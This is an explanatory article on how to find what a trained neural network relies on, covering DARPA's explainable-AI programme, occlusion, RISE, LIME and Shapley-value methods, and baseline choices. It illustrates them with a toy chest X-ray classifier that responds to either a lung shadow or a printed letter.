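# Explanation nets and the observer approach: finding out what a trained neural network relies on

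## What are explanation nets and the observer approach?

Explanation nets and the observer approach are two ways of finding out why a trained neural network produced a particular output. In the observer approach, a person changes the network's input and infers what the network relies on from what happens to the output. An explanation net is a second neural network that engineers train to pick out the activity or inputs that mattered in the first one. Both methods address the problem that a neural network can classify an X-ray or score a loan application without giving reasons, and the people who built it usually cannot give them either.

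Early AI programs had less of this problem because they applied logical rules to symbols that a person could more or less read, and they could print a trace of their steps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), attributes the loss of such traces partly to AI's success. The older programs were easy to follow but too expensive and too brittle for the real world. The methods that overtook them learn from data and build their own internal representations, which nobody designed for people to read.

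### Layers, activations and scores

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. The first layer takes in raw numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each of its nodes multiplies those numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the sum. Each later layer does the same with the output of the layer before it, and there may be hundreds of layers.

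During training, an algorithm sets the network's weights. It runs the network on many examples, measures the error each time and nudges the weights in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that people therefore specify how models learn but not what they learn.

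After training, the weights stay fixed, but each layer's activation, the list of numbers it computes, varies with the input. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and a standard formula turns it into a probability. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 2.2 gives 0.9, and −2.2 gives 0.1. A language model produces a logit for every word or piece of a word that could come next.

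The same change can look different in logits and in probabilities. If a logit doubles from 2.2 to 4.4, the probability rises only from 0.90 to about 0.99. Anyone who measures how much a feature "contributed" has to choose a scale first.

A post-hoc explanation explains a trained network without altering it. The network being explained is called the target network. DARPA also funded work on designing networks that are easier to understand from the start, but this doesn't help someone who already has a trained network and a puzzling output.

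### Where the two names come from

The terms explanation nets and observer approach both appear in *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, an August 2017 Scientific American article by Ariel Bleicher. The article quotes David Gunning, who managed DARPA's explainable AI programme, on a method that treats an AI system as a black box: "You experiment with it and try to infer its behavior." It calls this method model induction or the "observer approach". Model induction was DARPA's own term, which the agency's 2016 call defined as experimenting with any machine learning model, as a black box, to infer an approximate model that people can understand. The article puts "observer approach" in quotation marks just before Gunning's remark, but it is unclear whether he coined the term.

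Bleicher's example was a picture of a cat. A programmer cuts the picture into pieces, feeds them to the network one at a time, and sees whether the tail, the paws, the fur pattern or something unexpected leads to the right answer.

Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, led one of the DARPA projects. His team proposed an explanation net, a second network trained to learn which activity in the first was most important for a given decision. Fern told Scientific American that a complete explanation would trace every firing of every node, but that this audit trail would be "completely uninterpretable to a human." An explanation net gives up some exactness to produce an explanation a person can read.

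In Oregon State University's podcast episode *AI, explain yourself*, Fern compared explaining a network without looking inside it to explaining another person's behaviour from the outside. The guess may be good, "but it's still just a guess." Fern compared looking inside to putting someone in an MRI machine, with the advantage that artificial networks are much smaller than brains and researchers can inspect every detail of them.

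The objection has some force, but it applies to what people infer from an experiment, not to the experiment itself. If covering part of an image makes a score fall from 0.9 to 0.1, the fall is a fact about the network. A conclusion about how the network will treat images that nobody has tried is a guess. Observation also requires no access to the weights, and DARPA wanted to pursue model induction because it could apply to almost any machine learning system. An explanation net, by contrast, is another trained network, and somebody has to check that the activity it picks out really mattered.

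The DARPA programme was broader than either method. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) write in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* that it was formulated in 2015 and that its research ran from 2017 to 2021. It was meant for end users, such as an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to pursue an algorithm's recommendation. The goal was for these users to understand AI systems, manage them, and trust them only as much as the systems deserved. In *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe eleven teams that developed explainable systems and a twelfth that studied the psychology of explanation. Fern's team was one of the eleven, and its design included an explanation neural network that reduces the workings of a decision-making network to a small set of features.

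Researchers now mostly use other names for these approaches. The survey by Barez and colleagues has sections on input attribution, which covers much of what an observer does, and on describing a network's internal states in natural language, where one language model learns to describe the activations of another. The two approaches overlap, since an explanation net can learn from the results of input changes. The older names are still useful because they distinguish evidence about what a network does when its input changes from evidence about what happens inside it.

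### An X-ray classifier with two clues

Fuxin Li, a member of Fern's team, developed an explanation algorithm that exposed a serious flaw in a network trained to recognise COVID-19 from chest X-rays. According to Oregon State University's December 2021 article *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, one of the features the network used was a large letter "R". The letter only marked the right side of the image and carried no medical information, but such a marker can still correlate with a diagnosis in the training data, for example if most of the sick patients came from one hospital with its own way of labelling images.

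We can describe a toy version of this case completely. Suppose an image classifier gives a score for "disease" on the probability scale, and each image has three patches that may contain, respectively, a shadow on the lung, a letter printed in the corner, and some background detail. The score is 0.9 if the shadow, the letter, or both are present, and 0.1 if neither is. The background has no effect.

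| Lung shadow | Printed letter | Background detail | Score for "disease" |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | present or absent | 0.9 |
| present | absent | present or absent | 0.9 |
| absent | present | present or absent | 0.9 |
| absent | absent | present or absent | 0.1 |

The score is 0.1 + 0.8 × max(s, l), where s is 1 if the shadow is present and 0 if not, and l is defined the same way for the letter. A doctor would want the network to use the shadow and ignore the letter, but both affect the score in exactly the same way.

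Nobody has such a table for a real network. An ordinary photograph has too many patches to try every combination, and it is rarely obvious what the relevant features are. The toy case is useful because its table gives the right answer, so any explanation can be checked against it.

### Three meanings of "relies on"

The network gives an image with both the shadow and the letter a score of 0.9. Whether it relies on the shadow here depends on what we mean by "rely on", even though the table fully describes the network's behaviour.

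Relying on a feature could mean that the output changes when the feature changes. In that sense, the network doesn't rely on the shadow, because the letter keeps the score at 0.9 when the shadow is removed. The shadow does the same when the letter is removed, so someone who removes one patch at a time would conclude that the network relies on nothing, which is plainly wrong.

It could also mean that the feature alone is enough for the output. In that sense the answer is yes, including for the letter. The experiment with the cat picture tests this by feeding in each piece without the others. It can show that the tail is enough for the answer "cat", but not that the network needs the tail.

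Philosophers call these two ideas necessity and sufficiency. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) gives the examples that air is necessary for human life and being a mammal is sufficient for having a spine. In pure logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x, and vice versa. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) points out that this does not hold for causes. If a feature is a necessary cause of an output, it makes no sense to conclude that the output is a sufficient cause of the feature.

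Necessity and sufficiency also require different experiments. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tests necessity by changing only one feature and counting how often the output changes. It tests sufficiency by holding that feature fixed, varying all the others, and checking whether the output can still change.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) gives exact definitions, and they apply to sets of features as well as single ones. Write f(S) for the network's average output when the features in a set S keep their values and random draws from some reference distribution replace all the others. Then f(all) is the ordinary output, and f(none) is the average output when nothing of the original input remains. For a small tolerance ε:

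- S is sufficient if f(S) lies within ε of f(all).
- S is necessary if f(everything except S) lies within ε of f(none).

The second condition is stricter than the everyday meaning of "rely on". It requires that what remains after removing a feature be about as uninformative as no input at all, whereas most people would say that the network had relied on a feature if removing it lowered the score from 0.9 to 0.6.

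The toy classifier illustrates these definitions if we take "replaced" to mean "absent". For the shadow alone, f(S) is 0.9, the same as the ordinary output, so the shadow is sufficient. The image without the shadow also scores 0.9, which is 0.8 above the empty image, so the shadow is not necessary. For the shadow and the letter together, f(S) is again 0.9, and the remaining background scores 0.1, the same as an empty image, so the pair is both sufficient and necessary. A search for a small sufficient set could stop at the shadow and miss the letter, which a hospital would want to know about. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* therefore proposes searching for sets that do well on both conditions, with an adjustable weight between them. In this example, that search would return the pair.

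A third meaning is that the feature is represented inside the network. Researchers usually look for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information off the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but that is only weak evidence that the network uses it. The toy network's first layer takes in every pixel, so it might well register the background detail, and a probe could then find the detail there even though it makes no difference to the score.

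*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier technique, amnesic probing, in which researchers locate information with a probe, then delete it from the activations and measure how the network's behaviour changes. They found that a probe's success does not necessarily mean that the information is important for the task. Similarly, an explanation net may have learned to report what the target network's activations contain, but showing that the target network uses that information requires a further experiment.

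### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Suppose a hospital asks why the classifier flagged the image with both clues, and the explanation is "because of the shadow on the lung". A doctor would probably accept this because it is the sort of reason a doctor would give, but it leaves out half of what the network responds to.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the target network uses. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Researchers judge plausibility by asking people. The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI* recounts two user studies that examined whether people found machine-generated rationales plausible. People's reactions cannot establish faithfulness, because they do not know what the network uses either. Judging faithfulness requires comparing the explanation with the network. An explanation that pointed to the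 printed letter might seem absurd to the doctor, but it would be the more useful of the two.

The research programme that gave rise to the two names did not always distinguish these qualities. DARPA suggested that model induction might one day use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. It also suggested training a second deep network to generate explanations, much as networks learn to caption images, without explicitly identifying the features inside the original. Either method could produce fluent, sensible reasons that have little to do with the target network's calculation. Even a faithful explanation can fail if the user misunderstands or misuses it, and *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (2024) treats the user's ability to understand and use an explanation properly as a separate requirement.

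Explanations also differ in how much they cover. Some explain the output for one input, such as why a particular image scored 0.9. Others cover a whole class, such as what makes the network answer "disease" in general. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), the slides that introduced the DARPA programme to applicants, listed understanding individual decisions and understanding the overall model as separate things to measure. In the toy case, the explanation for the class is "a shadow or a letter". For an image with only a shadow, the explanation is the shadow, which is both necessary and sufficient in that image.

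An explanation of the class made by averaging over many single images depends on which images are in the collection. Suppose 95 out of 100 "disease" images contain both clues and the other five contain only the letter. Removing the shadow never changes a score, while removing the letter changes five. On average, the letter looks slightly important and the shadow looks irrelevant, although the network responds to both in exactly the same way. If those five images contained only the shadow instead, the ranking would flip, even though the network would be the same.

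## How can changing the input show which features drive the output?

The simplest way to find out whether a network uses part of an image is to cover that part and run the network again. The main methods of the observer approach all build on this experiment. They differ in which parts they cover together and in how they turn the results into one attribution score per feature. Because of these differences, they give different answers for the X-ray classifier with two clues, even though the network's behaviour fits in a four-row table.

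### Covering one patch at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or just using its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a technique now known as occlusion. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian". If the ball was still visible, the network's top answer became "tennis ball".

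They also recorded activations inside the network while the square moved. In a picture of a car, the most active feature detector in the fifth layer responded to the writing on the car, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. In another picture, the most active detector responded to people's faces, while the output depended on a dog. These are a few hand-picked images, but they show that the most active detector in a layer need not respond to the feature that drives the output.

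Occlusion scores each patch by how much the output falls when that patch is removed. In the X-ray with both clues, the output stays at 0.9 when either clue is removed, because the other is enough to keep it there. Both clues therefore score 0, the same as the background.

Each of these zeros correctly describes the effect of one removal. A doctor can correctly conclude that this image would still have been flagged without the letter. But the resulting map is blank, even though a square covering both cues would produce a fall of 0.8. A shadow on the lung and a letter in the corner may be too far apart for any reasonable square to cover both.

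### Averaging over random masks

Covering several places at once gets around this. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, whose work DARPA's programme partly funded, cover random parts of the image thousands of times. A pixel's attribution score is the average output over all the masks that leave the pixel visible:

score(pixel) = average of f(masked image), over masks that keep the pixel

If the output tends to be high when a pixel is visible, the pixel gets a high score.

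RISE makes each mask by drawing a 7 × 7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarging it smoothly to the size of the image and shifting it by a random amount. It then multiplies the image by the mask, which dims the hidden regions to black, one of several possible baselines. The grid is coarse because masking every pixel independently would work badly. Tiny scattered changes can swing a classifier's output, and the number of possible masks is enormous. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per image for one network and 8,000 for another.

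In one of their examples, a network detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

Suppose each mask keeps each patch of the X-ray with probability one half. The classifier outputs 0.9 whenever the shadow is visible, so the shadow's score is 0.9. The letter's score is 0.9 for the same reason. When the background is visible, the shadow and the letter are each visible half the time, independently of each other. The output is 0.9 in three of the four combinations and 0.1 when both cues are hidden, so the background's score is the average, 0.7. RISE scores both cues 0.2 above the background, but only this difference is meaningful, since even the useless background scores 0.7.

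That difference also depends on the masks. If they keep each patch with probability p, the difference is 0.8 × (1 − p)². With p = 0.9, most masks hide at most one patch and the difference shrinks to 0.008, so the map is nearly as blank as the one from occlusion. An experiment can show that two cues can replace each other only if it removes both together reasonably often.

Petsiuk and colleagues compared the methods by deleting pixels in order of their scores and measuring how much probability remained on average, where lower is better. RISE scored 0.108, against 0.142 for a sliding square and 0.122 for LIME, a method described below. The comparison wasn't quite even, because RISE ran the network 8,000 times per image and LIME 1,000 times, while a square moving in the steps they used has about 440 positions. RISE's maps can be noisy, because even thousands of masks are a small sample.

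### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a surrogate to the results of the perturbations. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) starts from the idea that a network may be too complicated to describe as a whole but simple enough to describe near one input.

For an image, LIME first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. It then makes many altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out, and runs the target network on every copy. Finally it fits a linear model g, which gives each patch a weight and adds up the weights of the patches that are present. The fit minimizes

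L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the altered copies, f(z) is the network's output and g(z) is the surrogate's prediction. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) is the proximity weight. D measures how far the copy is from the original image x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance, so copies that resemble the original count for more. To keep the explanation readable, LIME also limits how many patches may have a non-zero weight.

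The same procedure works on text, with words in place of patches. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the explanation's list of weighted words revealed a problem that the high accuracy had hidden. The classifier was relying on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

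We can first apply LIME to the X-ray classifier without considering proximity, so that every combination of patches counts equally. The network averages 0.9 with the shadow present and 0.5 without it, so the shadow's weight is 0.4. The letter also gets 0.4, the background gets 0, and the intercept is 0.3. The resulting surrogate misses all four cue combinations by 0.2. It predicts 0.3 with no cues instead of 0.1, 0.7 with one cue instead of 0.9, and 1.1 with both, which is not a possible probability. The weights are correct in being equal for the two cues, but they imply that each cue adds 0.4 to the score. In the network, adding a cue raises the score by 0.8 if the other cue is absent and leaves it unchanged if the other is present.

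Proximity weights change LIME's answer. Suppose an image with one patch missing counts half as much as the full image, and each further missing patch halves the weight. Each cue then gets 0.27. If each missing patch cuts the weight to a tenth, each cue gets 0.07. As the neighbourhood narrows, LIME's answer approaches the 0 that occlusion gives. Each of these numbers is calculated correctly, but they describe the same network over different neighbourhoods, and a user who sees only the numbers can't tell which neighbourhood was used. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that the neighbourhood's width is particularly hard to set when there are many features.

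The limit on non-zero weights can distort the explanation more. If a user asks for only the most important patch, LIME has to keep one cue and drop the other, although the network treats them identically.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged such limits. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no set of patches can explain why, since the tone is everywhere. If the network is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing this to the user. In the X-ray example, that would reveal the errors of 0.2. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the many later variants, still lists poor fit, insufficiently local explanations and unstable results as the main problems these variants try to fix.

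### Sharing out the score

In game theory, Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players earns together. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, an explanation method based on them. SHAP treats the features as players and divides among them the difference between the network's output on the full input and its output when every feature is missing.

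Imagine adding the features one at a time in a random order and crediting each with the change in output when it arrives. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. As a formula, with n features and f(S) for the output when only the features in S are present:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain feature i, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. In the X-ray example, four sets don't contain the shadow.

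| Patches already present | Share of orders | Change when the shadow arrives |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| background | 1/6 | 0.8 |
| letter | 1/6 | 0 |
| letter and background | 1/3 | 0 |

The shadow's value is 0.8 × (1/3 + 1/6) = 0.4. The letter's value is also 0.4 by the same calculation, and the background's is 0. Of the shadow and the letter, whichever is added first gets all the credit, and each is first half the time.

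Lundberg and Lee argued for this particular division on the basis of three properties:

- Local accuracy: the scores, added to the output for an empty input, equal the actual output. Here 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.9.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets a score of 0.
- Consistency: if a network changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same whatever else is present, its score doesn't fall.

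They showed that among explanations that add up a score for each feature, only Shapley values have all three properties. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) also proves this. Occlusion lacks the first property on the X-ray, since its scores sum to 0 and leave a rise of 0.8 unexplained.

The theorem is a good argument for using Shapley values to divide up an output, but it assumes that we want an additive explanation. It also takes f(S) as given, which means that someone has already decided what to put in place of the missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys these methods and concludes that none is free of assumptions.

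Lundberg and Lee also tested whether people find the division natural. They told participants about three men whose joint earnings depended on the highest score any of them achieved. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, so they earned $5. Participants tended to divide it as $3, $2 and $0, the Shapley division. This game resembles the X-ray classifier, whose output also depends on a maximum. But the study measured how people like to share credit, so it is evidence that the explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful.

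### From LIME to KernelSHAP

LIME's unweighted fit and the Shapley calculation both gave 0.4, 0.4 and 0. This is partly luck, but the methods are closely related. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's weighted fit produces Shapley values exactly if its proximity weights are replaced by

π(S) = (n − 1)/(C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|))

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The limit on the number of features also has to go. The resulting method is called KernelSHAP.

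These weights are large for very small and very large sets of features and small for medium-sized ones, so they have little to do with closeness to the original. With 15 features, a set containing one feature has about 1,700 times the weight of a set containing seven. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the network exactly on those two inputs.

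On the X-ray, this leads to the same cue weights as the unweighted fit, but a different intercept and different errors.

| Cues present | Network | Unweighted linear fit | KernelSHAP's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| one | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

KernelSHAP's surrogate matches the network exactly when all the features are present or all are removed, but it is off by 0.4 when only some are present. For an X-ray with only a shadow, it predicts a score of 0.5, while the network gives 0.9. Local accuracy guarantees that the scores add up for this image, but not that the surrogate is accurate for images with some of the features removed.

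### Different networks, same Shapley values

Two other classifiers could also give 0.9 when both cues are present and 0.1 when neither is. One needs both cues and gives 0.1 if either is missing. The other adds 0.4 for each cue. A hospital would want to know which of the three it had, because they behave very differently on an X-ray with a letter and no shadow. The table shows each cue's score in the image with both cues. The RISE scores use masks that keep half the patches.

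| Method | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed | Each cue adds 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| RISE, above background | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Unweighted linear fit | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Only occlusion, the crudest of the four methods, distinguishes the networks. But it gives a score of 0 both to a cue that is enough by itself and to an irrelevant background, which the other methods tell apart. Running both occlusion and Shapley values helps here, because a feature with a large Shapley value and an occlusion score near 0 probably has a substitute somewhere in the input.

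*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) makes a similar point with an imaginary program that scores film reviews. The program gives 0.9 to any review containing "very good". If that phrase is missing, it checks for "nice" and gives 0.7, and if "nice" is also missing, it checks for "good" and gives 0.6. A review that contains both "nice" and "very good" gets 0.9, and its Shapley values are 0.417 for "good", 0.367 for "nice" and 0.116 for "very". "Nice" therefore appears about three times as important as "very", although the program never checked for "nice" in this review.

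This is how Shapley values are meant to work, since they average over possibilities such as the one where "good" is missing and the program falls back on "nice". One can instead report a minimal sufficient subset, a smallest set of features that gives the same output by itself, which here is "very" and "good". The X-ray has two such subsets, the shadow alone and the letter alone, and Camburu argues that a complete explanation would list them all. Which kind of explanation is better depends on whether the user wants to know what produced this output or what could have produced a similar one.

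### From 2ⁿ runs to a few thousand

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the network's output for every subset of the features. Three patches have only 2³ = 8 subsets, but RISE's 7 × 7 grid has 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion, which would take around 180,000 years at a hundred runs per second. Nearly everyone who explains a network with more than a couple of dozen features therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

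One way to estimate each feature's credit is to average it over a random sample of orders. Each order requires only n + 1 runs of the network and yields an estimate for every feature. On the X-ray, every order gives 0.8 to whichever cue comes first. With ten orders, the typical error is about 0.13. The two cues tie only about one time in four, and otherwise one appears more important by chance.

KernelSHAP instead samples subsets and fits all the scores together, so each run contributes to every feature's estimate. Lundberg and Lee found that this took fewer runs to reach the same accuracy. *Shapley Values* (2025) points out that if the network's output were a sum of separate contributions, the estimate would be exact once the sample contained enough different subsets. Sampling error comes from interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

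A simple trick called paired sampling helps a lot. Whenever we try a subset, we also try its complement, which contains exactly the features the first one left out. With random orders, we also run each order backwards. On the X-ray, each cue then comes first once, so two orders are enough to get the exact answer of 0.4. Researchers had used paired sampling for years because it worked, without a general explanation of why.

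Two 2026 papers provide one. In *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) add products of features to KernelSHAP's linear surrogate. For the X-ray, with s for the shadow and l for the letter as before, the score is 0.1 + 0.8s + 0.8l − 0.8sl. To get Shapley values, PolySHAP divides the product term equally between its two features, so each cue gets 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Fumagalli and colleagues also proved that KernelSHAP with paired sampling gives exactly the same estimates as a PolySHAP fit with all two-way products, without fitting those products.

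Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain more generally why paired sampling helps. Any function of subsets is the sum of an odd part (half the difference between the outputs for a subset and its complement) and an even part (half the sum of those outputs). Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Paired sampling separates the two parts, so the even part no longer affects the estimate. Their method, OddSHAP, drops the even part, which lets it fit more complicated interactions.

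This also explains the table of three networks above. Those networks have identical odd parts and differ only in their even parts, so no method that estimates Shapley values, however accurate, can distinguish them. The product term in PolySHAP's fit could, since it is −0.8 if either cue is enough, +0.8 if both are needed and 0 if the cues simply add up. Converting the fit into one score per feature loses that information, which seems a pity when the goal is to explain a network.

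The new methods are still impressive as estimators. In tests with roughly 100 runs per feature, OddSHAP had the best average rank of about ten methods. On a prediction task with 101 features, its mean squared error was 0.13, against 0.75 for LeverageSHAP, an improved version of KernelSHAP, and 2.7 for random orders. RegressionMSR was somewhat more accurate than OddSHAP on a small language model and an image classifier. It fits decision trees to the sampled outputs and then corrects for the trees' errors.

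All of these methods choose which subsets to try without using what earlier runs have shown about which features matter. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) uses those results to choose subsets as it goes. It keeps a statistical model of the outputs so far, which includes how uncertain the remaining outputs are. It then tries the pair of complementary subsets that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. An earlier method of this kind, ShaplEIG, could take up to 23 hours to choose and analyse 2,048 runs. ShapleyOG is between 233 and 1,634 times faster, with about the same accuracy.

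Across 14 test problems, ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every limit from 256 to 8,192 runs, and it sometimes needed only about half as many runs as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. But choosing the subsets takes around a quarter of an hour for 8,192 runs on the larger problems. Rundel and colleagues found that this extra time is worthwhile if one run of the target network takes a tenth of a second or more. If a run takes a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner.

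Estimating Shapley values for a few dozen features, or even a hundred, now takes fairly little computation. I would be more cautious about neural networks with many features, since the image and text classifiers in the ShapleyOG tests had only 14 to 16 features.

The evidence for larger inputs comes mostly from models of tabular data. When someone needs explanations for millions of inputs, even a few hundred runs per input may be too many, and training a second network to predict the scores can be worthwhile.

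### Two runs, two explanations

These methods rely on random samples, so running one twice on the same network and input can give different explanations. The effect is moderate for LIME on images. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) explained each of 100 images ten times and compared the rankings of the top ten patches. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), LIME's rankings averaged 0.889.

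KernelSHAP has the same problem. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) describes three runs on the same input, with identical settings, that each picked a different set of four relevant features. Over 20 runs on that input, 74% of the features picked at least once were picked every time. The paper attributes the variation mainly to the random choice of subsets.

A second source of variation is the background sample, the set of data rows that supply substitute values for missing features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) explained one fixed network 20 times with different background samples. With 50 rows per sample, 11% of feature pairs had an unstable order, meaning it flipped more than 10% of the time. With 200 rows, the figure fell to 4%, but the explanations took four times as much computation. Retraining the network left 87% of pairs unstable. But a retrained network may rely on different features,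 so those changes aren't necessarily errors in the explanations.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, examined how this affects someone who reads only the top of the list. In one of their examples, a classifier refuses a loan with high confidence. In one run, the main reasons are the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. In another run with the same network and applicant, they are savings, checking account status and credit history.

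How often this happens depends heavily on the data. On two small datasets, the feature that was most important on average came first in 96 to 97% of runs. On a larger set of credit records, it came first in only 70%, and two runs disagreed about the top feature 43% of the time, even though the scores barely changed. When features have nearly equal scores, as with the X-ray's two cues, a tiny change is enough to reorder them. With 1,000 random orders, each cue's score would typically be within about 0.01 of 0.4, but one would still almost always rank above the other.

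Explanations can become more repeatable without becoming more accurate. When Hwang and colleagues condensed the background data into a few representative points, the results varied much less from run to run, but on the credit records the top three features usually differed substantially from those obtained with the full background data. Changing the background changes f(S), and therefore the Shapley values that the method estimates.

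They recommend running the explanation several times and reporting the spread. For the X-ray, this would show that the two cues have overlapping scores, instead of ranking one above the other. Repeated runs can be slow, though. A single run on 9,000 credit records took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, so five runs would take about five days.

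## What should replace the part of an input that is removed?

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so part of an image can only be removed by replacing it with something else, called the baseline. Covering a patch with a black square, for example, gives the network a different image, and the square itself may affect the output. The choice of baseline can therefore change an explanation completely.

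*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including occlusion, RISE, LIME and SHAP, by three choices: how the method removes features, what behaviour of the network it measures (such as the output for one image or the error over a whole dataset), and how it summarizes the results. The methods in the previous section disagreed mostly because they summarize results differently. How a method removes features determines the meaning of f(S), the network's output when only the features in S are present.

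Covert and colleagues require f(S) to stay the same whatever values the removed features had. Blurring fails this test because a blurred patch still depends on the original, and a large, soft object such as a mountain remains visible after blurring. LIME also fails when it explains tabular data, because it replaces a category with one of the other categories, so the replacement depends on the original value.

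### Five ways to cover a shadow

Suppose the toy classifier gives a score of 0.9 to an X-ray with a shadow on the lung and no printed letter, and we replace the patch that contains the shadow. Suppose also that the shadow is soft enough to remain visible after blurring, and that the classifier responds to sharp speckles as it does to a letter. Finally, suppose a quarter of all X-rays have a shadow in this place, but half of the X-rays with similar surrounding tissue do.

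| Replacement for the patch | What the classifier detects | Average output | Score for the shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even grey | neither clue | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Blur | the shadow | 0.9 | 0 |
| Random noise | a "letter" | 0.9 | 0 |
| The same patch from other X-rays | a shadow in 1 of 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A patch generated to fit its surroundings | a shadow in 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The network and the image are the same in every row. The two zeros are misleading, because the blur never removed the shadow and the noise removed one clue but added another. The other scores are reasonable, but they come from different comparisons. Filling with grey compares the shadow with featureless tissue, and using sampled patches compares it with a typical X-ray. Using generated patches shows what the shadow adds to what the rest of this X-ray already suggests.

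Real networks have similar problems. Image classifiers respond strongly to the sharp borders of black and grey patches, according to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), which summarizes the Oregon State team's work for DARPA. Blurring avoids these borders, but the team found that the blur Petsiuk and colleagues had used was sometimes too weak to hide the object from the network. They now blur more heavily and check that the score for the fully blurred image is close to 0.

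A patch from another X-ray may contain a rib that doesn't line up with the ribs around it. The resulting image is off-distribution, meaning it is unlike the images the network was trained on. Training doesn't guarantee how a network behaves on such images, so the output may be a poor guide to how the network treats real X-rays. A generative model can produce a patch that fits, but then the explanation also depends on that model. If the generative model always drew a shadow there, the shadow would score 0 even if the network relied on it.

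Engineers can also train a network with random parts of its inputs blanked out, so that it learns to treat a blank as missing information. This works well for a new network, but it doesn't explain one that is already in use, such as in a hospital.

### Should the replacement fit the features that remain?

With Shapley values, this question has led to a long dispute. SHAP fills in the missing features with values from other cases in the data, and there are two ways to choose those cases:

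- Break the links between features: draw the missing values from all the data, whatever the remaining features are. Researchers call the results marginal or interventional Shapley values.
- Keep the links: draw the missing values only from cases that match the remaining features. These are conditional or observational Shapley values.

As Sarpong and Commey note, the two agree only when the features are independent of each other.

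Suppose half of a hospital's X-rays have both a shadow and a letter and the other half have neither. All three networks output 0.9 when both clues are present and 0.1 when neither is, so they behave identically on the hospital's data. The table gives the Shapley values for an X-ray with both clues.

| Network | Links broken: shadow, letter | Links kept: shadow, letter |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only the letter | 0, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.2 |
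| Uses only the shadow | 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Either clue is enough | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 |

In each case f(none) is 0.5, the average over the hospital's X-rays. For the network that uses only the letter, if we break the link between the shadow and the letter, adding the shadow changes nothing, because the letter still comes from a random X-ray. If we keep the link, an X-ray that has the shadow must also have the letter. Adding the shadow alone then raises the output to 0.9, so the shadow gets half the credit even though the network ignores it.

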